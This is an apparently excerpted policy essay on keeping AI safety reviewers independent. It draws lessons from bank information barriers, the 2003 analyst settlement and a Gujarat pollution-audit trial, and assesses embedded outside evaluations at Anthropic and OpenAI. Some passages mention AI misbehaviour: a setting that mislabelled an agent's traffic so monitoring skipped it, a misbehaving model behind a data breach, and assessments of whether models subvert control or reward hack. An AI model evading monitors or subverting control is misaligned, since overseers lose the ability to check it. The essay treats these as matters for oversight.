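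Schuett expects auditors to annoy people and sometimes to delay a launch by weeks or months. These are real drawbacks, but a reviewer who never delays anything is probably finding few problems. More seriously, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Schuett therefore regards outside auditors as an important complement and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary, because developers should not "grade their own homework".

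### Can auditors understand the models?

The strongest practical objection is that few people know both AI and internal audit. This is hard to dismiss because competence was the quality that predicted less misconduct in Ege's study. The certificates Ege counted would also be a poor measure of competence here, since an excellent accountant may be unable to judge a biology test.

Schuett suggests hiring some professional auditors and teaching them about AI, and hiring some AI governance experts and teaching them to audit. AI tools could help both groups.

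The objection that auditors know too little about machine learning is much weaker outside model audits. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT audit skills carry over well to system-level audits, and that governance audits already have established methods. Several of the failures at AI companies were in systems or governance. An auditor with little knowledge of machine learning could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff when they should stop a test and who had to approve a restart. The same auditor could have found that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors.

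A company could assign its own researchers to audit its models for a year. They would have the necessary skill, but they might soon work again with the people they review, which is the danger of using audit as a training post. The company could reduce this risk by not having them audit their old team or the one they plan to join, though at a small company that might leave them with very little to audit.

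Outside specialists have fewer ties of this kind, but the 2011 banking guidance notes that they need time to learn a company's data and systems, and that someone inside the bank should be able to understand and evaluate their work. An AI company that followed this guidance could hire outsiders for the hardest tests, but its chief auditor would still need enough technical skill to recognise a bad test.

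## Studies of information barriers in financial firms

Besides using auditors and validators, banks manage conflicts between their departments with information barriers. These are rules and physical or technical separation meant to stop information or influence from passing between parts of a firm. Economists have tested these barriers by examining share trades and bank analysts' published ratings. The results suggest that barriers can reduce bias considerably, but that confidential information still gets through in some places. An AI company could copy only part of this design, because a safety reviewer needs most of the information that a bank's barrier would block.

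### One bank, several loyalties

A large bank may advise a company on a takeover, lend it money, trade its shares and publish research on whether investors should buy them. All these services are legitimate, but together they give staff confidential information they could misuse and reasons to bias their advice.

Advance knowledge of a takeover is valuable because the target's share price rises by 20% on average on the day the merger becomes public, according to Newswise's *Protecting confidential information within a bank may not be compatible with profit*. Bankers advising on the deal know about it well before that day, and their bank may also run mutual funds (pooled investments for the public) that could profit from the information. Lenders also receive confidential information, because borrowers send them financial projections and acquisition plans.

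The danger for research analysts is pressure on their judgement. Their ratings should help investors, but a company that gets a "sell" rating may hire another bank to manage its next share offering. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, investigators in the early 2000s alleged that investment bankers, who win and carry out such work, helped evaluate analysts and so influenced their pay. Investigators also alleged that bankers influenced which companies the analysts covered and implicitly promised potential clients favourable research.

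### How a barrier works

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank for advice on buying a rival. The bank reveals the two companies' names only to the advisers who need to know them. These advisers work apart from the traders, under different managers, and keep their files where traders can't open them. The bank's compliance staff put both companies on a confidential watch list and check whether anyone at the bank buys the rival's shares.

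Compliance staff investigate suspicious trades and record the security, the date the investigation began, the sums involved and the outcome. Hilder Law's *Requirements Under the Insider Trading & Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988* adds that they must not drop an investigation just because the employee's department doesn't normally handle confidential information. The rule is sensible because a leak is most worrying when it reaches someone who should never have had the information.

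When advisers need an analyst's expertise, compliance staff can bring the analyst "over the wall", log the date and reason, and stop the analyst from publishing on the company until the confidential information is public. They can also chaperone (sit in on) a conversation across the barrier. Compliance staff and a few senior managers are "above the wall", meaning they can see information on both sides, so the arrangement depends heavily on their honesty.

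Customers can't see whether a bank's staff respect the barrier. Lipton and Mazur argued in *The Chinese Wall* (an older name for these barriers) that a barrier alone would not meet the expectations of ordinary investors and might not protect a bank in court. This was part of an old dispute with another lawyer, Leonard Chazen, who thought a barrier was enough. Lipton and Mazur wanted banks to add a restricted list of companies whose shares they would not recommend. Such a list deprives customers of advice, and adding a company to it may hint at a secret deal. But an outsider can check whether a bank published a recommendation much more easily than whether its staff shared information privately.

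### Funds that seemed to know

Avci, Schipani and Seyhun argue in *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* that eighty-five years of public policy on banks' conflicts of interest have had limited success. Two studies of lending help show where information barriers are weak.

In *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, Massa and Rehman (2008) compared mutual funds that belonged to the same group as a lending bank with other funds. After a loan, the affiliated funds increased their stakes in the borrower by far more than the other funds did. They tended to buy shares that later did unusually well and sell shares that later did badly. This suggests they had private information and were not merely supporting the bank's customers.

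The pattern appeared mostly in funds close to the lending bank and in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman conclude that the information travelled informally, for example between personal acquaintances. Distance would probably matter much less if the funds had got the information from a shared database. But a fund near the bank may also be near the borrower, and so know more about the borrower without any leak from the bank, which makes the evidence only suggestive.

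In *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, a 2007 draft of a study published in 2011, Ivashina and Sun could identify more precisely who knew a secret and when. Large loans often come from a group of lenders that includes insurers, mutual funds and hedge funds as well as banks. A borrower that wants to change the interest rate needs every lender's agreement, and it typically explains its finances to all of them on a private conference call.

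Ivashina and Sun took the lenders' names from the borrowers' regulatory filings and checked that the information did not become public until several days later. They then compared these lenders' trades in the borrower's shares with two other sets of trades:

- trades in the same shares by institutions that were not part of the renegotiation
- the same lenders' trades in other companies' shares

In the month after a renegotiation, the informed lenders outperformed by about 8.8% at an annual rate, or roughly 0.7% in that month. This is hard to explain by skill or by luck with a particular share. Skilled managers should have done as well with their other shares, and if the borrower's shares had been unusually easy to predict, institutions without private information should have profited too.

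These lenders mostly had what Ivashina and Sun call "ethical walls", which are written procedures without the physical separation common inside banks. The study is therefore better evidence that a written policy alone is a weak barrier than that banks' stronger barriers fail.

### Why another study found little

By contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little evidence that investment banks' clients made short-term trades on secrets the banks learned as takeover advisers, lenders or managers of share offerings. They tested for this in several ways, using records of US trades through individual brokers from 1997 to 2002.

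The studies examined different groups. Griffin and colleagues tested whether confidential information reached a bank's clients. Massa and Rehman studied funds in the same financial group as the bank, and Ivashina and Sun studied investors who had received the information legitimately but had to keep it from influencing their trades. A bank could keep information from its clients even if its staff shared it with colleagues at affiliated funds.

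The studies also use different data. Broker records can show trades around a particular event, but an investor who wanted to hide a trade could place it through an unconnected broker. Reports of a fund's holdings include purchases through any broker, but they can miss shares bought and sold between two reports. They also make it harder to tell whether a change in holdings came before or after news.

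Investigators may also look more closely at takeovers than at loan renegotiations, because the price jump is so large. Traders would then be more careful with takeover secrets. None of the studies directly refutes the others, and together they suggest that leaks depend on how close people are and how likely they are to get caught.

A parent bank can also harm its funds. *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups* found that funds run by commercial banking groups tended to underperform, which is surprising if they regularly receive valuable confidential information. One possible reason is pressure to hold shares in the bank's borrowers. In the American sample, however, the funds underperformed by less, and the paper found no relation between performance and measures of conflict with the lending division.

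### What the 2003 settlement ordered

The clearest test of a barrier against influence began in April 2003, when ten large banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators. They paid about $1.4 billion, including money for independent research and investor education. Two more banks settled on similar terms in 2004. The SEC also barred two analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget, from the industry. The banks and both analysts neither admitted nor denied the charges.

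The SEC's *Addendum A* barred the banks' investment bankers from supervising analysts, evaluating them, influencing their pay or deciding which companies they covered. Senior managers outside investment banking had to set the research budget. A significant part of an analyst's pay had to depend on the quality and accuracy of their research, which a bank could judge partly by comparing ratings with later share prices.

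The settlement allowed bankers to ask an analyst about a proposed deal through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present. If a bank's committee wanted the analyst's view before approving the deal, the bankers working on it could attend, but the analyst also had to have a chance to speak to the committee without them. This is a good rule because people often soften criticism in front of those they are criticizing.

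Each bank had to pay for an independent monitor, whom it couldn't dismiss without the SEC staff's written approval. The monitors found that the banks had effective procedures, but all the monitors recommended improvements. According to GAO, examiners checked compliance with the settlement 36 times from 2005 to 2010 and found problems in eight cases. At one bank, the electronic barrier failed to block messages between analysts and bankers for nearly nine months.

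The most important weakness was in the pay rules, which barred firms from tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue but let them tie it to the profits of the whole bank. Investment banking might contribute a lot to those profits, and state regulators, institutional investors and academics told GAO that this left analysts with a reason to avoid negative ratings.

### Fewer "buys", but less information

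Analysts became less optimistic. In a study that GAO reviewed, the ratio of "buy" to "sell" ratings at banks and brokers reached 35 to 1, then fell to 3 to 1 by June 2003. Much of this fall can't be due to the settlement, because the ratio began falling in mid-2000, as technology shares were collapsing, and the industry's first new research rules arrived only in 2002.

Comparisons between banks help separate the two causes. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) compared the ten banks in the settlement with the next ten largest brokerages. Analysts in both groups became less positive, but those at the settling banks began issuing pessimistic ratings much more often than the others did. The settlement is a plausible reason for the difference, though these banks had also suffered the worst publicity.

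In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) looked for bias more directly by comparing analysts whose employer had recently managed a company's share offering with analysts who had no such tie. Before the reforms (November 2000 to August 2002), the affiliated analysts were more likely to recommend the shares. Afterwards (September 2002 to December 2004), this difference disappeared, but affiliated analysts were still more reluctant to issue negative ratings. In an earlier version of the study, Wang, Kadan and colleagues concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal".

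The ratings also became less informative overall. "Buy" ratings became rarer and told investors more, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and told them less. A simple calculation shows why this is surprising. The most that a rating can tell investors, on average, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ratings in category i and H is in bits, with one bit being the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If analysts issued only "buy" and "sell" ratings, H would be about 0.18 bits at 35 to 1 and 0.81 bits at 3 to 1. More balanced ratings could therefore have told investors much more, but investors seem to have learned less.

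One likely reason is that many brokerages replaced their five-level scale with a three-level one. If analysts used every level equally, the switch would reduce H from 2.3 bits to 1.6. Some analysts may also have lowered ratings to look independent, without any new reason to dislike the shares. Reviewers in an AI company could likewise issue more warnings to prove their independence, and managers would then learn less from each one.

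Other studies also found mixed effects on quality. Of the four studies in GAO's review that examined how investors reacted to ratings, three found that rating changes were either no more informative or less informative after the reforms. One investment manager told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

The finding that bias in "buy" ratings disappeared may not hold for some banks. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a later study in which bias persisted at the sanctioned banks until new analysts replaced the old ones. At banks outside the settlement, both old and new analysts remained biased. This is evidence that the stricter terms, or the shock of the penalties, changed how the sanctioned banks hired or trained analysts. It also suggests that new rules may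 take years to change the habits of people who learned their jobs under the old ones.

Some of the bias may have moved into "top picks", the label analysts now often give their favourite shares. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that these are more likely to be shares of investment banking clients. They have still been better investments than shares with an ordinary "buy" rating, so the label restores some of the detail that a three-level scale removes. Unlike retail investors, institutions can tell good top picks from bad ones.

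### Do the settlement's terms still bind?

The settlement's terms no longer bind the banks. In 2010, a court removed many of them, mostly where industry rules offered similar protection. It refused to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone, because it thought such talks would undermine their separation. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that the agency agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining terms, and the court has since approved the change.

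Banks must still follow Rule 2241, introduced in 2015 by FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator and the model for a proposed AI standards body. The rule requires information barriers and prohibits bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. It covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement, but it lets each firm decide when conversations between bankers and analysts need a chaperone.

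Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the stricter rule on chaperones. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that analysts at several settling banks had improperly solicited business for a proposed share offering in 2014, while the settlement was in force. Cook has an obvious interest in defending FINRA's rule, but his example is fair evidence that the settlement didn't prevent all misconduct. It can't show how much worse the analysts would have behaved without chaperones.

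### Blocking influence while sharing information

A bank's information barrier keeps client secrets from traders and analysts, and it stops bankers from influencing analysts' conclusions. It would usually be a mistake for an AI company to copy the restriction on information, because a safety reviewer who can't see training records, internal messages or the version of a model without safeguards is more likely to miss a danger. The company should instead block influence over the reviewer's pay, promotion, timetable and wording.

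| Part of the financial model | Version for an AI company | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supervision and evaluation | Research and product managers don't supervise or promote reviewers | Yes |
| Bankers have no say in the research budget | Product managers can't cut reviewers' staff or computing power | Yes |
| Bankers can't choose which companies analysts cover | Product managers can't exempt a model from review | Yes |
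| Analysts can speak to a committee without the bankers | Reviewers can speak to the board without the people who want to launch | Yes |
| Chaperoned contact | Open technical discussion, but a witness or log when managers discuss the verdict or launch date | Partly |
| Restricted list | Nobody may deploy a listed model until its review is complete | Yes, with a change of purpose |
| Physical separation and "need to know" | Reviewers work near developers and see their records | Mostly no |

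The rules on supervision and pay would need to be stricter than those at the banks. The settlement let the heads of research and investment banking report to the same executive only if that executive had no direct responsibility for investment banking. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI make the final decisions on deployment, so having a reviewer report to either of them would probably break an equivalent rule.

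Tying reviewers' pay to company-wide profit would also be more dangerous at an AI company than at a bank. A bank has several businesses, so losing one client may hardly affect its total profit, but an AI company may depend on a few models, so delaying one would affect its profit much more. The AI company could instead pay reviewers in cash or in shares of a broad fund that doesn't track the company's value.

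The settlement contains little about timetables because an analyst can usually publish a week later without holding up a product. AI reviewers would need a minimum review period that product managers can't shorten, as well as control over the final wording. In 2005, staff at two industry regulators recommended barring bankers from checking even the facts in draft research. The same ban would go too far at an AI company, since developers will often know when a reviewer has misunderstood a test. Developers could submit written corrections, and the reviewer could decide which to accept and keep a copy of the original.

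Some information should still stay behind a barrier. Developers shouldn't see secret test questions, for example. Two reviewers could also write down their findings before discussing them, which would make it less likely that both miss the same fault. These barriers protect the quality of the tests without preventing reviewers from examining the model.

### Judgements that leave no trade

Financial regulators have a large advantage over anyone policing influence on safety reviews, because each trade leaves a record of who bought what, when and at what price. Regulators can use later prices to check whether the trade was suspiciously profitable. Economists still disagree about how often confidential information leaks.

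A safety judgement may leave no comparable record. A manager might ask a reviewer in conversation to change "unsafe" to "needs further work", and the final report would not show the request. A period without accidents wouldn't show whether the manager or the reviewer was right, either. An AI company therefore has to create records deliberately, by keeping dated drafts, logging requests for changes and saving each reviewer's first conclusion before managers see it.

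The company could also use the comparison that economists use to detect bias in analysts. Employees and outsiders could each rate a different random sample of 200 records of a model's behaviour. If employees rated 10% of their records as serious and outsiders rated 20% as serious, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.5% of the time. The outsiders might be too strict, so somebody would still have to examine the disputed cases. The method also works only for judgements that reviewers make often, and a company may decide whether to release a powerful new model only a few times a year.

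## Outside assessors: who chooses, pays and edits them

Separating departments reduced banks' conflicts of interest but didn't remove them, and an AI company that reorganises its own staff will probably get the same result. The usual remedy is an outside assessor, but the company may still choose and pay the assessor, decide which systems the assessor can access, and remove passages from the report. The best evidence of how much these powers matter comes from a trial with factories in Gujarat, India.

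### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to commission an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose an auditor, agreed a fee and paid it directly. The auditor measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases and reported the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could easily lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

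Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
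- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

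The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. This is the more important result, because an honest report helps people who live near a factory only if it leads the factory to pollute less.

Some auditors worked in both systems during the same period and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives, not from recruiting more honest people.

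### A package of changes

The trial can't show how much each change contributed. An auditor who cares only about money will report a violation honestly if

q × F < c × P

where q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, F is the value of future work for that client, c is the chance that a re-check exposes a false report, and P is what exposure would cost the auditor.

Suppose, for illustration, that future work is worth $3,000 and an honest report has a 60% chance of losing it. Honesty then costs the auditor $1,800 on average. If a false report has a 20% chance of exposure and exposure costs $5,000, lying costs only $1,000 on average, so the auditor does better by lying. Random assignment would solve the problem by reducing the chance of losing work over an honest report to zero. Doubling the penalty would also solve it, by raising the average cost of lying to $2,000. The trial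 changed both the cost of honesty and the cost of lying at once, and the higher fee may also have helped by letting auditors afford real measurements.

An AI company that copied only one of these changes therefore couldn't expect the same results. For instance, a central fund would do little if the company still chose who received the money.

An assessor can also depend on a company for something other than money. METR took no payment for its study at Anthropic, but it needs a company's permission to study the next unreleased model. An organisation that relies on such access for its research and reputation could lose a great deal by offending the company.

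Re-checks would be harder to copy in AI safety review. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but a second AI assessor who repeated a test or recounted some records might honestly reach a different view of what the results mean.

### From short visits to a standing promise

According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI company's internal systems in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting mislabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring skipped it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a strong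 argument for letting assessors work inside companies.

In the pilot, Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report describes no formal process that would have applied if the company had refused to act.

METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to further visits, which brought the total to six days. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

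In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside reviewers much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessment staff. Under his proposal, a company could redact material that was commercially or security sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

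Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an assessor can't learn that from the model alone.

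OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, checking whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions. Each assessor would take the parts that match their expertise. This uses specialists efficiently, but it could leave nobody responsible for a danger that falls between two parts.

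The principles also give companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is clearly right for a security flaw that a hacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

### The agreements compared

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research and METR had worked with the company before. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares their terms with those of METR's study at Anthropic from August to October. A dash means the accounts cited here don't give the term.

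| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, and why | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training, and alignment | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
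| Time and staff | About two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months | – | – | Six weeks |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | – | – | – | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Access | Interviews and internal data; Anthropic could refuse requests | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Models' internal workings | Versions saved during the run, its transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
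| Internal-only models | Records of their performance only | Includes unreleased models | – | Includes versions still in training | Can test at least one but can't publish the results |
| Redaction right | Covered most of the key evidence | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | – | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The scopes are narrow but well chosen. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with only a test version of the model could hardly check the third claim, because it concerns what happened in practice.

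METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run and the agreed access. This freedom is valuable because an assessor limited to the company's questions may miss important ones. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it should count for little as independent assurance.

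### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of any of the agreements. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026. They will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the test intended.

OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could misuse the power to turn away a harsh critic. It would help if assessors published how many people the company rejected and the type of reason it gave.

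Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. Publishing this makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing, though it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

The clause on internal-only models is the weakest. Transluce can't publish any results about them, and its summary mentions no exception for serious findings. If Transluce found an internal-only model misbehaving like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, it could tell OpenAI and its directors but not the public. Delaying publication by a few months would protect most of OpenAI's fair interest in keeping an unreleased product secret from rivals.

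The redaction clause is also broad. Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to request the removal of "other non-public information" could cover most of a report's evidence. Apollo's agreement is better on this point because it rules out redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

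If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise the concern with the committee directly. The committee is suited to hearing a serious warning because it can halt a release, despite its members' ties to the business. It would be a slow way to settle many disputes over redactions, and a three-week dispute would take up half the pilot.

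The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is the best clause in the agreement, because executives can't soften the report before the directors see it. No government body is on the list of recipients.

### Was this employee-level access?

Many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of what Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

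Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who wants to report a problem without telling a manager is therefore unlikely to use this route. Because the rule is in writing, staff at least know what is allowed, which matters after OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed.

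Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the account, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can only say that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it is most restrictive when the company has kept no record, which is when an employee's memory is most useful.

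Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was providing deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

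These are good reasons to begin with a limited pilot, but the access is still not employee-level. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge from September.

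Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. If the second assessment still excludes Slack and most employees, it will be hard to explain those limits by saying the work is a first attempt.

### Who controls publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. A month earlier, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI then endorsed "editorial independence".

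The companies feared that embedded assessors might carry trade secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors at work and barring an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure is sensible for individuals, but if a company applied it to whole organisations, METR could have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose a comparison of the two companies.

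Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's heavily redacted November study is an example. No wording of a redaction clause can remove this conflict, so it matters who decides disputed cases, and under the agreements described here that is usually the company.

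According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarised the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to redact it, because the company can withhold the conclusions as well as the evidence. The approval right is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, even if Anthropic uses it only with new evaluators.

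These were negotiating positions, and OpenAI's November agreements were better than readers of the reports might have expected. Apollo and Transluce will both publish their own reports and can disclose their limits. But an assessor with a weaker reputation might have had to accept worse terms.

A government assessor with public funding and no commercial ties can still do little if a company can refuse it access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the UK AI Security Institute test its new models. This would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute did publish tests of two OpenAI models on 1 December, so OpenAI, at least, had not ended access completely.

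### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

The phrase "independently assessed" could describe a three-day test or a year of unrestricted inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, they check continuously and could detect deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

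The levels would give customers and regulators a quick way to compare audits. A six-week pilot with selected documents belongs near the bottom, however skilled its staff. The highest level may not yet be achievable. The levels measure how much an audit can establish, so an audit could rank highly and still conclude that a company's models are dangerous.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, these conditions include full editorial control for the evaluator, disclosure and management of conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties to the developer, and no payment or other reward that depends on the result. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

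A common standard strengthens assessors in negotiations, because each can refuse a bad term without looking unusually difficult. It works only if most of them keep to it, because if a company can find one competent organisation willing to accept less, the others will be under pressure to follow, as Gujarat's auditors were. Public pressure may help prevent this. In September, a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

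Charnock and colleagues also recommend that assessors have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. Assessors would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

Continuous presence would also stop a company from inviting assessors only when it expects good results.

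### A standards body, or the law

The company still chooses its assessor under all of these conditions. An industry standards body could take that choice away. The proposed model is FINRA, which securities firms fund and the SEC oversees.

AI safety review could adopt most of the Gujarat design. A central body could collect a fee from every large developer, keep a list of qualified assessors, assign them to companies and send a second team to repeat part of the work. Assessors could then publish harsh findings about a company without fear of losing their next assignment.

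The danger is that the companies would control the body that assigns their assessors. FINRA can't adopt whatever rules its members prefer, because the SEC must approve most of its rules. Brokers that deal with the public also generally have to join. A voluntary AI body without a similar regulator above it might write lenient rules, or lose members if it wrote strict ones.

Another approach is to require outside evaluators by law, as the EU Code does for its signatories and Illinois will from 2028. This prevents a company from avoiding review altogether, but it does not make the evaluators independent if the company still chooses and pays them. Gujarat's environmental audits were compulsory under the old system, and most violations still went unreported.

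Some industries go further and use government inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that the OCC keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Banks pay for much of this through fees to the OCC, but they can't pick their examiners or edit the results. This suggests that whether a company can withhold an assessor's pay matters more than whether the company is the source of it.

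### Scarce skills

Few people can judge whether a training method encourages deception, and many of them already work for AI companies. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Assigning assessors at random is also difficult because there are so few organisations, and those such as Goodfire and METR do different work.

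But the number of people needed is not enormous. If five companies each hosted a permanent team the size of Apollo's, they would need 30 assessors. Doubling the teams to cover more subjects would bring this to 60. The leading companies could easily fund that many through a levy, although training them would take time, and assessment would take experienced people away from other safety research.

A body that assigns assessors could also pick at random from only those with the right skills. Even if there were just two candidates, neither could be sure of getting the work by pleasing the company. Where only one organisation is qualified, someone outside the company could at least set the terms of its work.

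### Security

Charnock and colleagues argue that having outside assessors work on a company's premises can be safer than having them test a model remotely. Remote testing may require the company to send credentials over the internet, and anyone who steals them might reach sensitive systems. An on-site assessor can work on a company laptop in a locked room, with a log of every file opened. Similarly, in American patent cases, opposing experts read secret source code on secured computers and can't take copies away.

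Assessors can also agree not to join a competitor for a fixed period. If that agreement is strict enough, they might pose less risk to trade secrets than the company's own engineers, who may be able to move to a rival immediately.

Legal risk is a more awkward problem. An assessor's report may become evidence in a lawsuit, as happened when a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments stay voluntary, companies that invite scrutiny create documents that could be used against them, which puts them at a disadvantage to companies that refuse. This is one of the best arguments for making assessments compulsory, since every developer would then bear the same risk.

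### Assessors' own ties

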